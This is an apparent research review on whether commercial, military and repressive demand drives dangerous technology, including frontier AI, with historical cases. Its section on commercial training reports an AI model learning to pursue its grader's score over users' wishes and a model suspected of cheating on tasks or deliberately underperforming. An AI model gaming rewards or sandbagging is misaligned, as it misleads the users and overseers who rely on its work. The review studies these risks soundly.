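The same follow-up has unusually direct evidence of how much this ability is worth to its users. In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, or $600,000 over 250 working days at that rate. When OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30 percent of their team's computing power. In response to a separate question, they said they would give up 40 percent of their team's staff. People answer hypothetical questions loosely, and OpenAI doesn't pay its own list prices, but demand on this scale inside one company would still be enough to pay for a great deal of development without outside customers.

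METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as the others did in eight. This was a pilot study with a single task.

Models do worse when nobody has defined the problem for them, and for now they may be better at answering research questions than at choosing them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems and that its staff found none of the tests useful. Infobae reports that some OpenAI researchers complained that agents lack "research taste", though one had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for much longer.

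METR also estimated the combined effect of these abilities at Anthropic. Its researchers concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as before October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. They thought AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Naam mentions a competing analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs.

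Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company did so to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. Anthropic evidently believes that its rivals would gain from this information, as one would expect in a race.

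Automated AI research is partly a by-product of commercial coding agents. OpenAI's researchers do much of this work with coding agents, which the company also sells to other businesses. Ordinary customers therefore pay for much of the underlying skill, and the developer has to add only the skills specific to AI research.

### Whether obedience comes with commercial training

If useful training also made models obedient, dangerous capabilities that arise as a by-product would matter less for loss of control, because even a very capable system would do what people wanted. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to select for docility, much as dog breeders did. Whether developers succeed depends on what the training rewards.

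In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a person, a computer program or another AI model. Usually a model scores well by doing what the user wants, but graders can make mistakes, so training can also reinforce behaviour that scores well but isn't useful.

Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested whether a model follows its grader's preferences or those of its users or developers when the two conflict. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single training run, taught each one that these preferences conflicted, and observed which it followed. The later versions followed the grader's preferences more. Reinforcement learning had apparently taught the model to pursue a high score somewhat independently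 of the people whose wishes the score was supposed to represent.

That run included no safety training, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the tendency would remain in a finished product. The experiment also followed only one model, and real users rarely say that they disagree with the grader. Still, it shows that training a model to do well at tasks does not automatically make it obey users.

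*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) gives a mathematical account of why a trait like this might spread. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 rounds of training. If every round uses the same kind of task, a trick that works only on that kind can earn a reward 1,000 times. If the developer spreads the rounds evenly over 100 kinds of task, each such trick can earn a reward at most ten times, but a habit that works on every kind can still earn one 1,000 times. Working out what the grader rewards is such a habit. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same computing power, favours strategies of this kind.

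This weakens the hope that commercial pressure will produce docile AI, because developers use varied training to make one model useful to many different customers. But following instructions is also a habit that works nearly everywhere. If graders consistently reward it and are hard to fool, varied training should strengthen it as well. The framework explains why varied training favors general habits, and the quality of the grading strongly influences which ones it favors.

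### Whether customers insist on control

Customers do notice some failures of obedience. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often struggles to work out what the user wanted. He finds it very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. Most of the feedback he saw was negative, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company had more work to do on making its models pleasant to work with and promised to prioritise it. Users run into this fault every day, and the market pushed OpenAI to address it, as the sceptics expect.

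Mowshowitz also worries that Astra may cheat on tasks or deliberately underperform, and a customer who gets a plausible result might never find out. OpenAI's own researchers have a milder form of this problem. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that they often have to supervise agents closely because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of correcting. They still value the agents highly, despite the time they spend supervising them.

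Customers may also accept a less obedient model if its price is low. Mowshowitz notes that on most of OpenAI's own charts, Astra reaches a given level of performance at a far lower price than Anthropic's Fable. Many customers may have no reason to worry about disobedience. Someone who uses a model to summarise emails, for example, gives it little opportunity to cheat, and may sensibly prefer a cheaper model to a more obedient one.

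Sales after the models' cheating rates are published would be better evidence. If businesses that use AI agents for important work move away from the models that cheat most, or pay extra for those that cheat least, then they want control and lacked only the information. If nothing changes, most of them probably consider the cheating tolerable. Even a strong reaction would not reflect the harm to other people, which customers have little reason to pay to prevent.

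## Statistical studies of military research and of AI bought for repression

Armed forces have funded research for generations, and Chinese police departments have been buying facial recognition since the early 2010s. Both have left enough records for economists to measure the effects of this spending. Simply comparing firms that won contracts with firms that didn't can mislead, because governments tend to choose firms that were already doing well, and those firms might have filed more patents anyway. Economists therefore look for cases in which some firms or places got more money for reasons unrelated to their own prospects.

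### What a firm earns when the state is the only buyer

Companies have little reason to develop a missile with their own money, since the state is the only buyer and could force down the price once the missile is developed. The state could promise a cash prize, but it would have to describe the invention before anyone had made it.

The economist William Rogerson argued that the American system deals with this problem by letting firms profit from production. *An Economic Framework for Analyzing DoD Profit Policy* (Rogerson 1992) explains that the Defense Department often has only one possible supplier for a specialised item, so it bases the price on expected cost and adds a profit. In *Profit Regulation of Defense Contractors and Prizes for Innovation*, Rogerson treats part of that profit as a prize for the research that won the firm the contract.

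For example, suppose two firms compete to design a radar, and the production contract will bring the winner $400 million in profit. If they are equally likely to win, each has reason to spend up to $200 million of its own money on the design. The state then gets up to $400 million of research without ordering it, and pays for it later through the price of the radars.

When the price is fixed in advance, a contractor can also profit from becoming more efficient, according to IDA (2013), an American defence research institute. A firm that has agreed to sell radars for $10 million each and learns to make them for $9 million keeps the difference. The government eventually learns the real cost and offers less, but only after it has negotiated the next contract. If each contract covers 100 radars, the firm might earn an extra $100 million on each of two contracts before the price falls.

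By this account, armed forces can get firms to invest in a dangerous capability just by making it known that they would buy it. But the prospect of a sale may not always work. Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024), in *Opening up Military Innovation*, found that the largest American defence contractors have merged into a much smaller group since the 1970s. The quality of their innovation declined relative to the rest of the private sector, even as their profits and assets grew substantially. A firm with few rivals may expect to win the production contract even if it does little research.

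### Whether military money attracts private money

If Rogerson is right, firms should spend more of their own money on research when a government contract might lead to large sales. *Buyers of First Resort* (Belenzon and Cioaca, 2022) tested this with data on $5.9 trillion of American government contracts and 4,520 listed companies between 1980 and 2015. It measured research by counting scientific publications and patents.

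To isolate the effect of the contracts, the researchers used changes in government budgets that individual firms had not caused. For example, when Congress gives an agency a windfall, firms that already supply that agency tend to win more contracts, regardless of how good their recent science is. The researchers also used changes in spending across whole industries and the shift in federal priorities after the Cold War.

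*Guaranteed Markets and Corporate Scientific Research* found that research contracts led firms to invest more in their own science. The published version, *Guaranteed Demand and Corporate R&D* (2025), reaches the same conclusion using data on $4.2 trillion of contracts. The earlier version also found that the effect has weakened as the government has increasingly awarded research and production contracts separately. That fits Rogerson's theory, because a research contract is worth less to a firm if another firm may get the production contract. But publications are a poor measure of secret weapons work, and the data on listed companies leave out start-ups.

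The rewards are also very uneven. *The Private Value of Innovating for the Government* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much research contracts are worth to the firms that win them. Only 7.5 percent of firms ever received a contract that ranked in the top quarter by value. Later production contracts made a research contract worth more only if the government awarded them without competition, and only for firms that were large or could do their own manufacturing.

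Public money could also displace private research, for example by hiring scientists whom companies would otherwise have employed. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War*, looked for this among industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and among individual firms in France. They used defence research because its budget depends heavily on wars and foreign threats. ITIF (2019), an American think tank, notes that defence research spending rose sharply in many of these countries after 2001. The study used such changes to predict how much defence money each industry would get, and then checked whether private research changed with it.

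Moretti and colleagues found that a 10 percent increase in government-funded research leads to a 5 to 6 percent increase in privately funded research in the same industry or firm. The effect in dollars depends on how much the government and companies were already spending. If the government funds $2 billion of an industry's research and companies fund $10 billion, another $200 million of public money brings in $500 to $600 million of private money. If the shares are reversed, another $1 billion of public money brings in $100 to $120 million.

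Private research in the same industry also rose in other countries. Firms may have been learning from foreign discoveries rather than taking part in an arms race, since most OECD members are allies. The study measures how much research firms did and how productive they became, but not whether the extra research made anything more dangerous.

### How long the effects last

Military money can influence research long after the military need has passed. *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) studies the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which organised much of America's civilian science for the Second World War. It uses data on all the inventions the office funded to trace how innovation developed in the places and fields the office supported.

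Those places became centres of technology, with more high-tech businesses and jobs until at least the 1970s. Gross and Sampat think this happened mainly because skilled workers and firms attract others to the same area. In an earlier version, *America, Jump-started* (2020), they also found that the war permanently shifted American innovation towards the technologies the office had funded.

Here the state chose the direction of research under the pressure of war, and private money later helped to continue it. But the American military also spent heavily during the Cold War, often in the same fields, so it is hard to say how much the wartime money would have achieved alone. The study relies largely on patents, which may miss the most dangerous work because governments keep it secret. In *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, Gross and Sampat warn against generalising too far from the war.

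### Letting firms propose the idea

A government that describes in detail the new weapon it wants will get only what its officials have thought of. The US Air Force used to run its research awards for small firms this way. One competition asked for a replacement for silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018 the Air Force added open competitions, in which firms could propose any technology they thought it might need.

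Howell and colleagues compared the two approaches. In both, three evaluators scored each proposal independently, and the Air Force ranked the proposals and funded those above a cutoff. Firms just above the cutoff should resemble those just below it, so later differences between them probably come from the award. The main sample had 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won such an award before. The researchers followed them until early 2023.

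| Outcome | Average in the sample | Effect of winning an open award |
|---|---|---|
| Later military contract outside the programme | about 17% | +11.4 percentage points |
| Later venture capital investment | about 7% | +12 points |
| Any later patent | about 11% | +8.9 points |
| A highly original patent | about 4% | +7 points |

Winning a conventional award had no positive effect on any of these outcomes. It only made the firm more likely to win another award from the same programme.

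Open competitions attracted younger firms, more of them from places like Silicon Valley, but this does not seem to explain the competitions' success. Firms that had previously applied to conventional competitions also benefited from open awards, and conventional competitions led to more patents when their topics were less specific. One of the researchers, Jason Rathje, worked for the Air Force, which had an interest in the reform's success. However, the comparison uses rankings that the evaluators made before anyone knew how the firms would do.

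An open award can show investors that a large military customer is interested in something the firm is already developing for private buyers. Anduril, a maker of military technology, won an open award in 2019, its first American government contract. By 2023 it had at least $756 million in contracts from the Air Force, the Navy and Special Operations Command.

Armed forces can therefore end up funding a dangerous capability without having foreseen it. A firm can develop the technology for civilian customers, show it to the military, and use the military's interest to raise private money. However, the study did not measure how dangerous the technologies were, and the programme does not fund secret projects. Many of the winners probably made harmless products, such as better paint.

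### Facial recognition after unrest

The most direct statistical evidence that governments buy AI for repression comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines whether local authorities buy facial recognition in response to unrest, whether it reduces later unrest, and whether the suppliers become more innovative.

They took 9,267 cases of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news reports. Only about a quarter were protests, and the rest were public demands, such as calls for a change of policy, or threats, such as to boycott. They also searched nearly three million government contracts for purchases from 7,837 facial-recognition firms, and found 28,023 such purchases by police and other security bodies. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

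When a Chinese prefecture (usually a city and the area around it) had about 18 more cases of unrest in a quarter, its security bodies signed roughly 0.7 more AI contracts in the next quarter, compared with an average of 1.7. Purchases were only slightly higher just before the unrest, so officials seem to have been reacting to it.

A growing city might have both more unrest and more money for technology, so Beraja and colleagues also used weather data. On days when people are protesting elsewhere in China, local weather such as thunder helps to predict whether a place has unrest. Officials do not control the weather, so if purchases rise after unrest that the weather helped to cause, the unrest probably caused the increase.

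The estimate that used the weather was almost twice as large as the one from the simple comparison. It depends partly on how a computer randomly divides the data, and across 100 different divisions the typical estimate was only about a fifth larger than the simple comparison's. Purchases rose after unrest under both methods.

The contracts do not include officials' reasons for signing them, and Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that they infer a political motive from the timing. Some of the contracts may have had little to do with surveillance, because the data include everything police departments bought from these firms.

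Police also use facial recognition against ordinary crime, and would presumably pay something for a system that could identify thieves but not protesters. The additional purchases after unrest are harder to explain by ordinary crime. In those purchases, the buyer seems to want the ability to control people, so the danger is not a by-product.

Police departments that bought more facial recognition hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of those new hires worked at desks. This is a small step towards the situation Forethought worries about, in which a ruler needs fewer people who might refuse his orders.

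### Whether it reduces unrest

Police buy facial recognition where they expect unrest, so places with more of it may have more unrest even if it works. Beraja and colleagues therefore tested whether weather that usually encourages unrest had less effect in places that had already bought a lot of facial recognition. An increase of one standard deviation in these purchases, which is a large but not extreme difference between prefectures, reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter. The reduction was at least half where police had also bought many high-resolution cameras.

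Facial recognition bought by public banks, hospitals and schools had no clear effect, which makes it less likely that well-run or technologically advanced places simply had calmer populations. But this is the least certain of the study's main results, because earlier purchases, unlike the weather, were within people's control, and because the effect was only marginally significant in two of the four main calculations.

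Newer evidence supports the same conclusion. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, presented at a conference in August 2026, used 8.2 million street-view images to map cameras in China and compared the map with 136,330 protests. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Cameras alone made no reliable difference to a city's total number of protests, although protests were rarer within about 200 metres of the most closely watched places. One explanation is that cameras mostly move protests elsewhere, while facial recognition lets the police find organisers before a protest grows. The facial recognition result is an association between cities, so it is weaker evidence of cause than the study that used the weather.

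Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*. They point out that recorded dissent in China has kept rising as surveillance has spread, and that large protests against pandemic restrictions broke out in 2022 despite heavy surveillance. People still protest about unpaid wages and seized land, and they can organise through friends and neighbours. Surveillance may also make people trust the government less, which could lead to more protests.

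These findings are compatible. If facial recognition makes people a quarter less responsive to one cause of unrest, most of the unrest remains, and new grievances can easily outweigh the reduction. Carrozza and colleagues accept that surveillance has made it much harder to organise anonymously and may be preventing some dissent.

Officials who believe the technology works may pay for it even if it doesn't. A police chief who has just faced a protest may buy it to show his superiors that he is doing something. But buyers would have less reason to keep paying if it never worked.

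### What the suppliers gained

Beraja and colleagues tested whether repression hinders innovation by tying up engineers in work that has no other use. They studied firms that won their first security contract in a prefecture with above-average unrest in the previous quarter. Within two years, such a firm had produced about ten more software products than otherwise expected, an increase of 49 percent. About five of the additional products were for commercial customers, such as shops.

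Firms that win contracts in tense places might have better political connections or more talented staff, so the researchers compared them with firms whose first contracts came from other public bodies, such as hospitals, in similarly tense places. Winning a security contract still led to almost ten more products. When they adjusted for the size of the firm and the value of the contract, the difference fell to about four and was no longer statistically significant. They argue that this adjustment removes too much, because a contract helps a firm partly through the money it brings in. When they used the weather to predict unrest, the difference was about four and was statistically significant.

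Firms may also benefit from access to data. A firm that works for the police can learn from huge numbers of faces and may be able to use what it learns in commercial products. Security contracts signed after unrest led to at least as much commercial software as those signed in calmer times, so the political motive did not seem to reduce this benefit. The researchers also found no sign that rivals without contracts produced less.

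These firms became about three times as likely to start exporting as firms with other government contracts. Su Mon Thazin Aung (2026), who studies Myanmar, reports that Pakistan's large cities are full of Chinese-built facial-recognition cameras and that Cambodia wants similar systems. Carrozza and colleagues consider such exports a greater danger than surveillance within China. China built its system over decades on top of a large network of local officials and informants, but a government without such a network can now buy important parts of the system ready-made. Carrozza and colleagues name Sri Lanka, Indonesia and the Philippines among the interested buyers, so demand is not limited to dictatorships.

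The study probably overstates how inventive the suppliers became, because it counts new products and major upgrades, most of which were modest improvements. The program that sorted products by customer was only about 72 percent accurate, so the division between government and commercial software is uncertain. The researchers also could not tell whether the growth in facial recognition took people and money from other kinds of AI. They do not claim that China's political stability depends mainly on AI, or that its AI industry depends mainly on repression.

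### How far the results apply to frontier AI

In most of these studies, the state funds a technology while it is being developed, or pays a specialised firm for which one contract can make a large difference. Frontier developers raise most of their money privately, and the state often buys a model they have already trained, so a government purchase may add much less to what they can build.

The estimate by Moretti and colleagues gives absurd results if we apply it directly to frontier AI. If companies spent $200 billion on research and governments funded $1 billion, it would imply that another $100 million of public money, a 10% increase, would bring in $10 to $12 billion of private money. The estimate comes from industries in which the state already paid for a substantial share of research, so we cannot use it to predict how a small buyer would affect a field with so much private money.

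Rogerson's problem is also less severe for a company with millions of paying users. Unlike a missile maker, which depends on one customer, it can recover its costs even if the Pentagon never buys anything. The state therefore has less influence over what the company develops, and the company can more easily refuse a contract it dislikes. The Air Force's open competitions are a closer parallel, because the firms were often adapting technology they had developed for private customers. But an award that transforms a start-up would hardly matter to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

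Police data may help frontier developers less than it helped Chinese facial-recognition firms. Millions of labelled faces are useful for training a facial-recognition system, but they would do little to make a general model better at writing software or planning.

These studies count patents, publications, products, contracts and protests, which don't measure loss of control because they don't show whether people could still correct or stop a system. A facial-recognition system that helps the police find a protester has no plans of its own, and the officials who buy it want it to follow their instructions.

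The evidence on forced submission is more relevant here because it concerns what buyers want. Officials who pay for facial recognition after a protest would probably also pay for a model that could read intercepted messages and work out who was organising the next protest. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) examines seven kinds of request that someone could make to a general language model, each involving an ability that existing surveillance systems use, such as recognising faces, mapping people's social connections or targeting disinformation.

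Police who wanted to use a general AI model for repression would not have to fund the research behind it. Chinese police paid specialised firms to develop and adapt facial recognition, but other customers have already paid for most of what a general model can do. Unless the developer refuses to sell to them or blocks such uses, police could get these abilities for little more than an ordinary business pays.

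## Historical cases of funding for technology its makers feared

For a few large projects, historians have letters, budgets and testimony that help show what funders knew about the danger when they agreed to pay, which is hard to learn from statistics on thousands of contracts. Historians of these projects can also work out whether the harm could have reached the funders, and what stopped the funding or failed to stop it.

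### The atomic bomb

In late 1942 Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran America's wartime research office, asked President Roosevelt for $400 million to move from studying whether an atomic bomb was possible to building one. According to *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget* (2011), Bush thought defending the request before a congressional committee would ruin the project's secrecy. Officials therefore hid the money in larger spending bills. The National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* reports that a few leaders in Congress knew about the project and told other members not to question it. When Senator Harry Truman asked about the expense, the Secretary of War persuaded him to drop the matter.

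The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, five times what Vannevar Bush had asked for. Wellerstein, in *The Manhattan Project*, counts more than 125,000 workers at its peak and about half a million people overall. Hardly any of the taxpayers who funded the project knew it existed, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that keeping Congress out left the project with very little accountability.

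The scientists began the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb. Scientific American's *What Was the Manhattan Project?* explains that this danger had faded by the first test in July 1945. Work continued with Japan as the target. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left in late 1944 after learning that Germany had given up on building a bomb, but nearly all his colleagues stayed.

The government was paying for the bomb's power to destroy cities. In 1942, however, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion might also set off nuclear reactions in the air and burn the whole atmosphere. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* prints a 1991 interview with Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical work. Bethe recalled that Robert Oppenheimer, soon to head the bomb laboratory, was alarmed enough to go and tell his superior, Arthur Compton.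 Bethe did a calculation and found the reaction incredibly unlikely.

Emil Konopinski and others later studied the problem in more detail. They deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure, and still found that the heated air would lose energy faster than the reactions could supply it. In their written analysis, finished in 1946, they called for further work because the argument was complex and few experiments supported it. Bethe had no such doubts, and told Horgan that at the test he worried only that the bomb would fail.

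Compton may have set a limit on the risk he would accept. The novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed him in 1959, reported that he would have stopped if the chance of disaster were above about three in a million (quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*). Horgan gives the figure as one in three million. According to *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, it is hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a number. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton.

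If Compton did set a limit of three in a million, it was more than 6,000 times stricter than the lowest limit in Jones's table of risks that a planner might accept for the benefits of AI. With about 2.3 billion people alive, Compton's limit amounted to roughly 7,000 expected deaths, not counting people who would never have been born, or about as many as the war caused every few hours.

The sceptics can fairly cite this case, since the people in charge took a danger to themselves seriously and had it checked. But the check required few resources, the physics was well understood and the result was reassuring. Nobody knows whether they would have abandoned a $2 billion wartime project if the check had found a one-in-a-hundred chance of disaster.

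### Two governments and biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon ended America's offensive biological weapons programme. He said publicly that such weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. His officials had also concluded that they had little military use. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so it gave up little by destroying its biological ones.

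The Soviet Union did the opposite, approving a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before it signed the convention that banned these weapons, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, which was presented as a civilian organisation. Its former deputy director, Alibek (1999), said in *Testimony of Dr. Kenneth Alibek* that he was responsible for about 32,000 employees and 40 facilities, and that Biopreparat made up more than half of the programme. If so, the whole programme employed fewer than about 64,000 people.

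Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, attributes much of the program's expansion to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Soviet leadership. Ovchinnikov feared that Soviet biology was falling hopelessly behind and saw military money as the quickest remedy. In one story, possibly apocryphal, he said that the leaders would pay nothing for ten new medicines but would fully support one weapon. Former colleagues told Zilinskas that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in weapons research. This is the reverse of by-product danger, since the weapons attracted the money and civilian science was funded as a side effect.

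Fear of the United States helped him. Security officers told scientists in the programme that the Americans were still developing biological weapons, although senior intelligence officials probably knew this was false. American agencies had encouraged the belief until 1971 by using a double agent to pass on false reports of a secret American programme, apparently without telling the rest of their government. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and concluded that this deception did not affect the decision.

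Some Soviet officers thought biological weapons were ineffective and, given the country's growing nuclear strength, unnecessary. American officials had won with much the same argument, but the Soviet officers lost. Zilinskas has to infer many of the reasons for the Soviet decision, because the government documents remain secret and the scientists he interviewed were too junior to know how their leaders had decided.

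The leaders knew that the danger could rebound on them. In 1937 a scientist from a Soviet military institute caught plague while working on a vaccine and took it to Moscow, where he and two other people died. Officials moved the institute away from the city and kept it running. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but the programme continued for more than a decade afterwards.

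The convention did not stop the Soviet programme either. Britain's draft would have banned research and allowed inspections, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions. A defector revealed details of the programme in 1989. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and diplomats pressed the Soviet government as many as fifteen times to close it, without success. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed and promised to abolish it, but Leitenberg says outsiders still do not know whether or when it completely ended.

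### A missile that worked

Project Pluto was an American plan for an unmanned, nuclear-powered missile that would fly low at about three times the speed of sound and carry several nuclear bombs. According to a history by the nuclear test site where engineers tried out the reactor (NNSS, 2023), the missile would have deafened, flattened and irradiated people along its route before dropping any bombs. Some in the military worried about the danger to allied countries. *Pluto* (1964), an admiring article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that engineers had reduced the release of radioactive particles enough that people on the ground would be safe.

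The Atomic Energy Commission and the Air Force paid for the project. By 1964, the Defense Department wanted to keep it going at about $20 million a year without committing itself to a weapon, while Congress, which had supported the research, wanted a decision. The project's technical leader, Theodore Merkle, had said in 1958 that the missile could be built and that the question was "do you want it or not?"

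In May 1964 Pluto's reactor passed a full-power test. A House committee took this as a reason to stop, because the engine now worked and the military had no stated need for it. The committee allowed $1 million to put the project into storage. Pluto ended on 1 July 1964, after costing $260 million.

Chapman University's *Project Pluto* adds that ballistic missiles had become reliable and that commanders considered Pluto too provocative. The danger may have made Pluto easier to cancel, but the magazine's long account of the dispute does not mention any member of Congress objecting to the danger. Members objected to paying for a weapon that nobody had decided to use. In Carlsmith's terms, the Air Force had found a fire-resistant table, at least as far as its allies were concerned. Russia has since worked on a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and the physicist Edwin Lyman discussed its similarities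 to Pluto with Scientific American.

### Research on more transmissible viruses

Health agencies have also paid for dangerous research in the hope of preventing disease. In 2011 two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, revealed that they had made forms of bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters hoped the results would help to recognise a dangerous strain in nature before it caused a pandemic.

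Everyone involved knew that an escaped virus could reach the funders and their families, but they disagreed about the odds. The epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated in 2014 that each year of such work in one laboratory would cause between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths on average. Ron Fouchier, who led the Dutch team, replied that an escape that spread should happen less than once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby based their estimate on past laboratory accidents, but Fouchier argued that his laboratory's precautions made those accidents a poor guide.

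In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the US government paused funding for research that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause affected about twenty projects, and roughly half of them later received exemptions. The government lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department introduced a review for such proposals.

An executive order in May 2025 went further. It ended federal funding for dangerous research of this kind in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight, and paused such funding in the United States until officials had written a stricter policy. It also required officials to plan for research that receives no federal money. This gap matters because an agency cannot use grants to control a laboratory that funds itself.

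### Leaded petrol

Buyers of leaded petrol wanted only an engine that ran smoothly, and the product had no military purpose. Researchers at General Motors discovered in 1921 that adding a lead compound to petrol stopped engines from knocking. They knew lead was poisonous, and Thomas Midgley, who made the discovery, had to take time off work to recover from lead poisoning. In October 1924 five workers died after exposure to the compound at a refinery in New Jersey.

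The manufacturer suspended sales in 1925 while the U.S. Surgeon General investigated. Alice Hamilton, a leading expert on industrial poisons, warned that the fumes would endanger the public. In early 1926, a committee found no good grounds for a ban but recommended further study, and sales resumed. For decades afterwards, the industry funded much of the research on whether its product was safe.

The companies had other options, including alcohol, which also reduced knocking. But anyone could make alcohol, while General Motors held patents on the use of lead. Drivers paid for the lead additive a few cents at a time. Its fumes harmed them and their children too, but slowly, and a driver who avoided leaded gasoline would still have breathed the fumes from other cars. Grace's customer with the AI lawyer is in much the same position.

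Leaded petrol began to disappear in the 1970s, partly because lead ruins catalytic converters, which car makers had started fitting to meet American rules on pollutants other than lead. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. It therefore kept its funding for most of a century after regulators discussed its danger in 1925.

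### A group that armed itself

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, paid for chemical and biological weapons with its members' donations and the profits of businesses such as computer shops. US Senate investigators estimated its wealth at about $1 billion in 1995. Its attempts to use biological weapons failed, but it killed eight people with nerve gas in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and at least 13 on the Tokyo subway in March 1995.

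The leaders expected an apocalyptic war and wanted the technology to be dangerous. Production accidents injured some members but did not end the programme. Most of the followers who funded it did not know it existed. Police raids after the subway attack stopped the work, and the group later went bankrupt.

Aum shows that a few people who want mass death can obtain a good deal of money, but that money may not be enough. Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed imprisoned members for a 2011 study, found that the group struggled to turn published science into working weapons. A similar group today might pay for an AI model that could help with the parts Aum found difficult.

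### When funders stopped

The cases suggest some reasons why funders keep paying or stop, but they are too few and too different to prove a rule.

| Case | Could the harm reach the funder? | Alternative at the time | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burning the atmosphere | Yes, along with everyone else | No other route to a bomb | Work continued after calculations ruled it out |
| American biological weapons | Yes, through an epidemic | Nuclear weapons | Ended |
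| Soviet biological weapons | Yes, and accidents had already killed people | Nuclear weapons | Expanded in secret |
| Project Pluto | Mostly allies | Ballistic missiles | Ended |
| More transmissible viruses | Yes, through a pandemic | Safer methods, though scientists dispute how much they can reveal | Paused, resumed and paused again |
| Leaded petrol | Yes, slowly and in small doses | Alcohol and other additives | Continued for decades |
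| Aum Shinrikyo | Yes, and some members fell ill | Not relevant, since it wanted to kill | Continued until the police intervened |

The American government gave up two weapons when it had other ways to serve the same purpose. It is hard to tell whether danger or uselessness mattered more, because a weapon with unpredictable effects is both more dangerous to its owner and less useful in a war. This supports Kapoor and Narayanan's view that poor control makes a product less valuable.

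But the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons too and still expanded its biological programme. Its leaders believed, or found it convenient to believe, that a rival was doing the same. Ambitious scientists and officers gained from the spending, and because the programme was secret, almost no one who might have objected knew about it. The US Congress could openly ask whether Pluto was worth the money, but it had no such chance with the atomic bomb. Open budgets may therefore do as much to stop dangerous projects as funders' fear for their own lives.

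### The projects that left no record

These cases are famous partly because someone paid for them. A proposal that an official rejects in a meeting may leave only a memo, or no record at all. Suppose officials consider 100 dangerous proposals and fund ten. If historians later find all ten funded projects but only one of the rejected proposals, the approval rate will appear to be 91 percent instead of 10 percent.

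A few early refusals are documented. In 1954 Teller proposed a 10,000-megaton bomb, hundreds of times more powerful than any previously tested, and the United States never built it. Historians know about the proposal because he was already famous and presented it to an official committee. Less prominent people have presumably had equally alarming ideas that nobody wrote down.

Secrecy distorts the record in the other direction, because some funded projects may remain hidden. The Soviet government denied its biological weapons programme for two decades, and without defectors historians might still know little about it. No project has killed everyone, but this is weak evidence that funders avoid such risks, since nobody would have survived to record it.

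The cases show that people have funded dangerous technology even when they knew about the danger, and they give some idea of what has made funders stop. For the reasons above, they cannot show how often people fund such technology.

### Why AI is harder to defund

Project Pluto had a single customer, the US government, and ended within weeks of Congress refusing to fund it. AI developers also have civilian customers, so their work would continue even if a government cancelled all its AI contracts. Leaded petrol is a closer parallel, because millions of people bought it for its usefulness and using it caused harm. But refiners could leave out the lead and still sell petrol, while a general model's dangerous capabilities are harder to separate from its useful ones.

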